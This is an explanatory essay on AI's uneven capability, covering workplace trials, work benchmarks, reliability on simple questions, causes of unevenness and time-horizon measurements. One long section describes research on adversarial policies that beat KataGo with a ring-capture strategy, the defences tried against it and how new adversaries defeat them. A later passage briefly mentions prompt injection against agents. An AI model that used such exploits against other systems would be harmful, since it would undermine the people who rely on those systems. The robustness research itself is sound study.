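Uneven capability would do less harm if people could predict it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people try to do so. Someone who sees a model answer one question correctly forms a belief about which other questions it can answer. The researchers collected about 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 kinds of task, and found them consistent enough for a computer to predict.

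They then compared these beliefs with what the models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people would choose to give it. People who see a model answer hard questions well also trust it with questions that look easier, and it gets some of those wrong. They would not trust a weak model with those questions. The result comes from questions in standard tests and from people's stated beliefs, so it does not show how often this happens at work.

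The METR trial is the closest workplace evidence, and its result is less encouraging. Its developers knew their projects thoroughly, and most had used language models for tens to hundreds of hours. Yet after weeks of practice on their own tasks, they still misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Experience teaches people little about AI's effect on their speed when they can't compare how long the same task takes with and without it.

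Users also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to judge whether its answer is right. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models mostly gave confidence ratings between 80% and 100%, whether or not their answers were right. That research covers models up to 2024, and newer ones may rate their confidence more accurately.

### Three causes of harm

When people do worse with AI, the model may have been weak at the task, the person may have relied on it too much, or the tool may have fitted badly into the rest of the work. These problems need different remedies. A better model would fix weakness at the task, but it could worsen overreliance by leading people to trust it more, and it might not improve how the tool fits into the work.

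Alibaba's trial is unusually useful because Ni and colleagues looked for all three among the top agents. The assistant seems to have been no weaker for them than for the bottom fifth, since its diagnoses matched both groups' final records about equally often. Overreliance also looks unlikely, because top agents used the assistant in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth, and were more sceptical of it in a survey.

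The remaining explanation is how the assistant fitted into the agents' work. Alibaba's agents handle two or three chats at once. Using the assistant seems to have led the best agents to spend longer in other chats, often starting on a new customer's problem, while the first customer waited. The researchers estimate that going from no use to use in every chat would raise top agents' response times by 8.6% and customers' repeat contacts within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. They call this evidence suggestive because they randomised access to the assistant, not switching between chats. If this explanation is right, a more accurate assistant might have made no difference.

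In the consultants' business case, by contrast, the first two causes worked together. GPT-4 misread the documents, and people who could have solved the case accepted its answer. In Kenya the assistant gave everyone both good and bad advice, and the harm came from which advice the owners chose to follow. Calling that overreliance would be a little unfair, since the stronger owners acted on the advice just as often.

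The METR slowdown is harder to classify. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, many of them specific to experienced developers working on large projects they know well. Developers with years of knowledge about a project have less to gain from a tool that lacks that knowledge, so the same model could have helped a newcomer.

Older evidence suggests that combining people with AI is difficult in general. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, and the results varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job now.

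### AI doing paid work alone

Testing AI without a human partner removes the problem of trust, but results differ widely on how good AI is. GDPval, a test by OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Graders compared AI's work with that of human experts without knowing which was which. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 matched or beat the expert in just under half of the tasks. OpenAI put the figure at 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released that December.

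Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reported very different results at about the same time. It tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects, which took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours to complete. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the test first appeared in late 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects.

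That score has risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 scored over six times the best result at launch but still failed on about five projects in six. Stronger models have come out since, including the two leading ones that fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work.

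Scores on the two tests differ partly because the tests sample different work. GDPval covers office occupations, while the freelance projects include video, audio, three-dimensional models and engineering drawings, and often require several files that fit together. Current models are weakest at visual and spatial work, so a test with more of it will produce lower scores even if it is fair.

Long projects also give a system more chances to fail. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, by Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), illustrates this. They gave models 615 questions from business school cases and scored the answers against checklists based on the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the requirements on average, but it met every requirement on only 49.6% of the questions.

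If a system met each requirement 88.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 48% of tasks with six requirements and about 16% of tasks with 15. This is only an illustration, because real failures tend to cluster, but it shows how the same model, with the same ability, can do very well on one test and poorly on another. A client who needs a finished animation cannot use one that is 88% right, but an employee can correct the mistakes in a good draft.

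Both tests leave out much of what a job involves. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that GDPval covers under 5% of US occupations. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole profession. Somebody has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using chatbots across the US economy and found that, apart from the limits of chatbots themselves, the main obstacles to saving more time were privacy rules and companies' private computer systems. These obstacles would limit the time saved even with a perfect model.

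### What has moved inside the frontier since 2023?

AI models have become much better at business analysis. Patel and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, released over about two years, on the same cases and found a gain of roughly 23 percentage points. Fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for all three of the leading models they compared. GPT-4 misled the consultants on this kind of work, so a case like theirs would be much harder to design now. But another AI model did most of the grading, which was checked against human graders on a sample, and no person used the answers to make a decision.

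Legal writing and analysis have probably moved inside the frontier too, because people in the law trial did better work with the tools, which is what the definition requires. The evidence for programming in large, familiar projects is weaker but still good. The best estimates went from a 19% slowdown to a probable speedup in about a year, and the later figures are biased in a way that understates the gain.

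AI still cannot do most complete freelance projects on its own. These projects could still be inside the frontier, because a designer might work faster with a model that fails five in six of them on its own. Testing this would require a trial in which freelancers did such projects with and without current AI, and METR's experience suggests that the hardest part would be recruiting people willing to work without AI.

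## How can a superhuman system fail at simple things?

A system can be far better than any person on average and still lose to a very simple strategy. Average-case performance is how well a system does on the inputs it normally receives, while worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst, including any that an opponent has chosen for that purpose. The game of Go is the clearest example of a gap between the two, because nobody disputes who won a game and the best programs have been much stronger than people for years. Language models also have such a gap on elementary questions.

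### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo is a free Go program and was the strongest one available to the public in 2022. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

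In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, just to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, which let the adversary predict KataGo's replies, but they did not look inside the network.

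The first weakness they found was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary created positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed while behind under the rules used for computer Go. The adversary then passed too and won. It won 99.9% of games this way after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

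They then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. Training the new adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. Deeper search helped KataGo only somewhat. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

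KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, yet amateurs can beat the adversary. The adversary is therefore not simply a strong Go player trained more efficiently.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary plays so that KataGo's stones gradually form a large ring around a small group of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it all at once, which decides the game. A human player would notice the danger in time, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

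Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the method by studying records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

Other people have since used rings to beat several more leading Go programs. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero even when it used 100,000 search visits per move. A person who understood the tactic could evidently adapt it to a new opponent better than the adversary could.

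Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from hand-made positions with a ring in progress. By May 2023, the old adversary could not win any of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move using a slightly different ring.

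In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024; AAAI 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of Wu's defence and two of their own. For one of their own, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. About 18% of KataGo's training games in each round were against the adversary, a far larger share than Wu had used.

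The researchers' other defence was to replace the network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its reading of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that it might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans when it searched deeply, and it won two of three games against professionals.

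They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
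| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Undefended KataGo lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits and 82% at a million, so it would presumably have lost somewhere between those figures at 65,536. Nine rounds of training roughly halved that, to 42%. The adversary that won those games took 26% as much computing power to train as its victim. Another, trained with less than 5%, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so an attacker with little computing power would have struggled against the best-defended program at full strength. Still, losing 42% of games to an opponent that wins by making rings is a very poor result for a superhuman player.

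Nearly all the successful attacks were rings. They differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but people find these differences subtle, and they don't make the ring harder to defend against. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, yet it lost to the next variation. It seems to have learned about particular rings but not the general idea, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

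The exception was the adversary that won 91% of its games. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then could not recapture, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

The vision transformer also lost to rings, so the convolutional network cannot be the whole cause. Even the original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may gain little from exploring strange positions.

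Their results leave some hope that KataGo can be defended. Training it to beat a known adversary took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. With a faster way to produce many different attacks, training might eventually cover every kind of ring. All the KataGo versions in these tests date from May 2024 or earlier, so a current one may be harder to beat.

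### Easy questions for language models

Language models fail at simple things even when no one is attacking them. On *Humanity's First Exam*, even the best five models averaged 86% when a question counted only if they got it right every time. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

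The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a stricter score that gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in all. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter score. On the stricter score, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

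As with the spatial puzzles, the drop is smaller than random errors would produce. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right for only about 70% of families. It did so for 92.4%, so its errors are concentrated in a few families and it is dependable on most of the others. It also solved every question at least once in four tries, so it has the ability to solve the questions in those few families but does not always apply it successfully.

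Kim, Gu and colleagues found similar clustering in smaller and older models. When they varied details such as the numbers in school arithmetic problems, the models' failures were systematic. Concentrating on the versions most likely to fail let them measure reliability with up to 156 times fewer runs than sampling evenly. An attacker looking for failures could save effort in the same way.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that most of the wrong answers come from misreading pictures, although only 316 of the questions (58%) include an image. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the model has misread the picture,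 because any further reasoning would start from the wrong facts.

Extra tries do not make the models reliable on harder visual tests either. The best of the eight models that Su and colleagues tested answered 65.6% of questions correctly within three tries, and none scored above 27.5% on counting. Even allowing for the test's bias towards hard questions, current models are clearly weak at counting objects in pictures.

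KataGo's trouble with rings, GPT-6.2 Astra's occasional slips and the general weakness at counting need different responses. Ordinary users may never meet a blind spot like the ring, but an opponent who knows about it can exploit it repeatedly. KataGo's deep search, which in effect rechecks the same position many times, reduced the losses to rings but did not end them. Occasional slips affect all users at a low rate, and taking the most common of several answers will remove many of them. Counting is better left to a person or to other software.

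The exam's questions came partly from a deliberate search for ones on which a model's failure would look absurd to an ordinary person, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably does better than 92.4% on the simple questions people ask it every day.

### Would people do any better?

KataGo's adversary practised against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, and it could consult that copy's network about any position. No human champion has ever faced an opponent with these advantages. If someone could freeze a Go champion and replay them millions of times, they might well find a silly-looking strategy that worked almost every time. Wang and colleagues accept that every player must have weak spots, since perfect play in Go is out of reach. On this view, the experiment is better evidence of the search's power than of any special defect in AI.

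That is a fair point about how the researchers found the ring, but it does not explain why the ring keeps working. Pelrine did not need to replay games against the bot on the Go server; he only needed to understand the trick. KataGo still lost to new rings after training on a great many examples. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit, and none of their defended programs met that standard.

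The weakness also appeared in several Go programs built by different teams, whereas human champions would probably differ in their weaknesses. People do share some, such as optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone even after they have been explained, much as rings of stones keep fooling KataGo. But unlike KataGo, a person who knows about an illusion can check it with a ruler.

Replaying an opponent millions of times is also a realistic test for AI, though the objection assumes it is unfair. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop a method on an open program and use it on a closed one, and players have used rings to beat FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. Human experts are safer partly because nobody can copy them and because they change their play after a strange defeat. Even if people and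 programs were equally exploitable in principle, a program that stays fixed after release would be easier to exploit in practice. Tseng and colleagues propose that programs could keep learning while an attacker is probing them, which would remove some of this disadvantage.

People also get simple questions wrong, sometimes more often than the best models do. Faisal reports that the human raters of *Humanity's First Exam* were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, or about one mistake in 11 answers. GPT-6.2 Astra made about one in 45. The selection of questions even favoured people, because *Humanity's First Exam* kept an original question only if at least three of four raters got it right. The raters' mistakes may have been mostly slips of attention that a second look would fix, as people's errors on the sofa-and-corridor puzzles seemed to be.

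### What a high average guarantees

A high average test score predicts a model's future results well when future tasks resemble the test and nobody is choosing them to make the model fail. Under those conditions, a model that is right 99.9% of the time will still fail about 1,000 times in a million queries, as Kim and colleagues point out, and you can't tell from the average which queries those will be.

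A benchmark score may not give the right failure rate for a particular user. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a benchmark score, which summarises behaviour on selected tasks, from reliability, which is the probability that the model will work without failure in future use under stated conditions. Someone who uses a model to edit letters will have a very different experience from someone who uses it to count stock in photographs, even though both can look up the same score.

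A high average win rate offers a program hardly any protection against an opponent who can exploit a rare weakness. Suppose the program always loses when a certain pattern appears on the board, and the pattern appears by chance in one game out of 100,000. The weakness lowers the program's average win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect. But an opponent who can create the pattern in nine games out of ten will win at least nine games out of ten. Training aimed at winning ordinary games puts very little pressure on the program to fix such a weakness.

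Greater skill tends to make a system more dependable in ordinary use. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the gap between solving a family of questions at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. In Go, deeper search made KataGo both stronger and harder to exploit. But greater skill has not raised worst-case performance to the level that average performance would suggest.

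It is unclear how far this applies beyond Go. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to make AI robust, because the program is far stronger than people, the opponent can only make legal moves and the main weakness is well known. They expect more open-ended uses to be harder to protect, and note that language models and image classifiers already fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. A language model can also be given a written warning about its weaknesses, whereas nobody can explain the ring to KataGo in words. Even so, half an hour of training that included such a warning did not protect the consultants who used GPT-4.

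## Why is AI unevenly capable, and is the unevenness shrinking?

AI seems to be unevenly capable mainly because developers can train it far more effectively for some kinds of work than others. Some weaknesses have disappeared within a year or two, but it is much less clear that the unevenness as a whole is shrinking, partly because the answer depends on which tasks one measures.

### Work that a computer can mark

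A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer can then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, its attempts are scored, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. This works best when a program can do the scoring, because training can then use a huge number of attempts. A program can check whether software passes its tests or whether the answer to a sum is right.

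Toner says AI has improved so quickly at mathematics and programming partly because results in those fields are easy to score. A business strategy is much harder to score, since it may take years to find out whether it worked. Another of Toner's examples is arranging children's summer camps, where a parent has to fit together dates, reviews and where the children's friends are going. This doesn't take great intellect, but it would be difficult to write a program that scores the result.

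If this explanation is right, models should lag at work that calls for judgment, and METR found in November 2026 that they do. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included tasks with no simple right answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some of their other capabilities kept growing exponentially.

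But judgment is improving too, so the lack of an automatic score seems to slow progress without stopping it. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Either skill at checkable work carries over to other work, or developers have found ways to train judgment directly.

This cause also distorts the evidence about AI, because people who build tests also want tasks that are cheap to score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that test tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Tests therefore overrepresent the work that AI does best.

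### Context, opponents and physical work

Some work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. A programmer can give a model a project's entire code, because code is text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages their research centre's finances at Georgetown. The colleague uses several awkward university websites and guidance that is partly out of date, and has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. Toner doubts that a system built to handle this work at Georgetown would be much use elsewhere.

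A brilliant new employee would struggle with those websites too, so this is only partly a weakness of the model. METR's tests largely avoid the problem by giving the people and the AI the same self-contained instructions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

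The same model can also be dependable in one setting and unsafe in another, depending on whether someone is trying to make it fail. A scientist who uses AI to analyse data has no opponent. An AI agent that reads web pages or email may encounter text that an attacker planted to make it misbehave, which is called prompt injection. Toner notes that this already keeps agents from being used more widely, and that armies face opponents with strong reasons to attempt such attacks. KataGo's losses to rings suggest that greater skill alone will not remove this difference between settings.

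Physical work is a more familiar weakness. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The boundary between mental and physical work is also unclear. Robots can already mix some new materials and measure their properties automatically, but other laboratory work is less routine. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite fit and builds another. Advising him by video call would in principle be purely mental work, but an experienced colleague would draw on decades of handling equipment to do it, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI doing it well without that experience.

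### Models that do not learn from experience

People get better at a job by doing it. A language model can use the information it has during a task, but it doesn't normally keep what it learns. In *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls this a major source of jaggedness and thinks it may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

Margondai and colleagues explain that continuing to train a model on each new experience tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old abilities as it acquires new ones. Models also need far more examples than people do. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

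Some failures on long tasks do not appear to come from poor memory. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models ran a simulated vending business, every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of failures and never recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how much text the model could hold at once, so more room for notes might not have helped.

Lasting memory would probably also make up for much of the missing context. A system that worked at Georgetown for a year and remembered it would learn which guidance was out of date. The lack of memory is a more important weakness than, say, trouble counting objects in pictures, because it affects almost every job that takes more than a few days to learn.

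### What laboratories choose to train

Companies also decide which abilities to work on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed patterns in models' scores on many benchmarks. After general ability, the next pattern was being good at tasks that involve acting on a computer but comparatively bad at vision and very advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic, which makes Claude, was known at the time for concentrating on programming agents.

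The pattern was only borderline statistically significant, but it matches what the company was trying to do. It also suggests that skill at programming did not automatically bring equal skill at advanced mathematics. Mollick likewise says that companies focus on whatever is holding their models back, and that mathematics improved rapidly once it became an obvious obstacle.

Moravec's evolutionary explanation of AI's weaknesses has not held up so well. Coey (2026) objects in *On Jaggedness* that AI has steadily caught up with people at recognising faces, producing language and working out what others are thinking, all skills our ancestors needed. Evolution therefore seems a poor guide to which tasks AI will master next.

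These causes should fade at different speeds. A company can collect training data for a neglected field and see results in its next model, but it can't give a model lasting memory until researchers invent a good method.

### A number for jaggedness

To find out whether the unevenness is shrinking, one has to measure it. Morris and colleagues start from a list of tasks. For each task they take the model's score, x, and work out how far it lies from the human average, μ, in units of the human standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

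z = (x − μ) / σ

In their example, any z above 3 counts as 3 and any z below −3 counts as −3, so that one wildly superhuman result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these clipped scores over all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[ Σ(z − z̄)² / N ]

A perfectly smooth model has an index of 0, and the highest possible value is 3.

They work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical third task, on which both models score two standard deviations below the human average.

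| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics z | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzle score | 41% | 75% |
| Visual puzzle z | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Index with the hypothetical third task | 1.70 | 1.76 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model improved much more on the puzzles, its weaker task, so its scores moved closer together and the index fell by 0.60.

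Adding the third task reverses the trend. Both models are equally bad at it, so as Gemini 3 Pro improves at everything else, the gap between that task and the others widens. The same would happen with any task on which both models stayed more than about 1.5 standard deviations below people. Someone could therefore show that AI was becoming either smoother or more jagged by choosing which tasks to include.

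The tests themselves also partly explain the original two-task result. Gemini 2.5 Pro was so close to full marks in mathematics that its z-score there could rise by only 0.5, compared with 2.6 on the puzzles. The contest therefore could not have measured a large improvement in mathematics. Even a model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because people's scores are distributed differently on the two tests. Clipping similarly hides any growth in a spike that is already three standard deviations above people.

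*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has true units. A small increase in a test score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. The article compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. The z-scores in the index work much like IQ points, so they have the same problem.

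The index is still useful for comparing models on a fixed list of tasks agreed on beforehand. Morris and colleagues present their figures as an illustration and leave measuring real models to future research.

An ability profile avoids some of these problems by showing each ability separately. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made one in 2025, using categories psychologists use for human thinking. Mollick reports that models were improving rapidly at reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little at memory. By that account, the profile was becoming more uneven in at least one important respect, though the profile covers no model newer than GPT-5.

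### Do a model's abilities rise together?

Benchmark scores seem at first to contradict this. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was nearly as high for benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as for those from the same field (0.79).

Epoch AI's work on Claudiness used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That combination accounted for about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark, so a model that was good at one thing tended to be good at the others.

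Other researchers have found different structures. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies, one that found three separate abilities in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found only a single ability. It argues that such analyses need a set of tests that covers most relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to develop such a set for people.

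Even a perfect general factor would not make AI evenly capable. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 on mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 on counting objects, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, yet every model is 50 points worse at counting. Factor analysis shows which abilities vary together across models, so it does not detect a weakness that all models share. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has.

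Comparing models from different years also inflates the correlations between tests. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so models released between 2019 and 2025 will rank in a similar order on almost any two tests. Epoch AI warns that the correlations might be weaker among recent models alone.

The general factor raises the question of why abilities improve together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

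Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. If Epoch is right, AI could keep improving across the board, but only while companies have the money to fix weaknesses one at a time. AI might then stay weak for years at work that few customers pay for.

### Time horizons in different fields

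METR's time horizons allow a more direct comparison of fields. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. On METR's software tasks, the odds of failure typically grow by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles, so a model with a two-hour horizon should complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

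In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from existing tests in several fields.

| Field | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and computer programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |

METR describes the individual estimates as noisy because many of the tests had no data on how long humans take, so METR had to estimate those times. It found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

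Whether the gap between software and computer use is shrinking depends on how it is measured. If software horizons are 50 times longer and horizons in both fields double every four months, the ratio will stay the same and the difference in hours will grow. But a factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, so computer use would reach any given human standard just under two years after software did. The unevenness between the fields could therefore persist indefinitely and still disappear, for practical purposes, from any job with a fixed standard.

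Self-driving does not fit this hopeful picture. It takes 20 months to double once, while a field with a four-month doubling time doubles five times in that period and grows 32-fold. The ratio between them therefore grows 16-fold, and self-driving also falls further behind in time.

The software figures have risen a great deal since then. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of four minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. The confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 figure is wide, from five to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the test. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

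Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a harder new test, MirrorCode, in which models work alone for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. By July the best model had scored 56%. No comparable recent set of horizons seems to exist for other fields, so the 2025 table is still the best available comparison.

A single horizon also hides unevenness within a field, even among tasks that take people about the same time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

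The gap between tidy test tasks and ordinary work may be larger still. In late 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

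Part of that difference arises because experts who know a project can be as much as ten times faster than the people METR timed. If they were all ten times faster, the remaining gap would be only three- to fourfold. Naam also compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation, since nobody had measured the same models directly on long enough test tasks. He argues that the gap grew between June and October, which would mean that unevenness between tidy and messy work was increasing. Five months of data from one company is weak evidence for a trend, but it is consistent with METR's results on judgment.

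### Will the gaps last?

The best-known picture of smooth progress is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It shows the computing power behind successive models and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-school student. The line continues up to an automated AI researcher or engineer. In her talk, Toner says she considers the chart the clearest example of someone expecting jaggedness to disappear. In 2024, some models could answer graduate-level science questions before they could count how often two lines cross, and children do not learn in that order. The labels are more defensible as a rough summary of average ability, and the general factor in benchmark scores gives this some support.

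Tomas Pueyo, a writer whose drawing Mollick discusses, makes a better argument for the same conclusion. In the drawing, AI's frontier stays jagged but expands quickly while human ability hardly changes, so eventually even AI's weakest points lie beyond what people can do. It would then hardly matter that an AI was worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, since it would be better than any person at both. METR's figures for software and computer use fit this argument well, because AI is improving quickly at both, with one about two years behind the other.

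Mollick replies that some of the gaps may not close that way. If models never acquire lasting memory, they could become superhuman in many areas and still be unable to do much of what people do. Toner thinks AI may eventually beat people at most or all things, but expects its strengths to remain very uneven until then. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive will affect who gains and loses power, so a gap of several years matters even if it eventually closes. Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, though they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to overcome its weaknesses. Some people expect automated AI research to have that effect.

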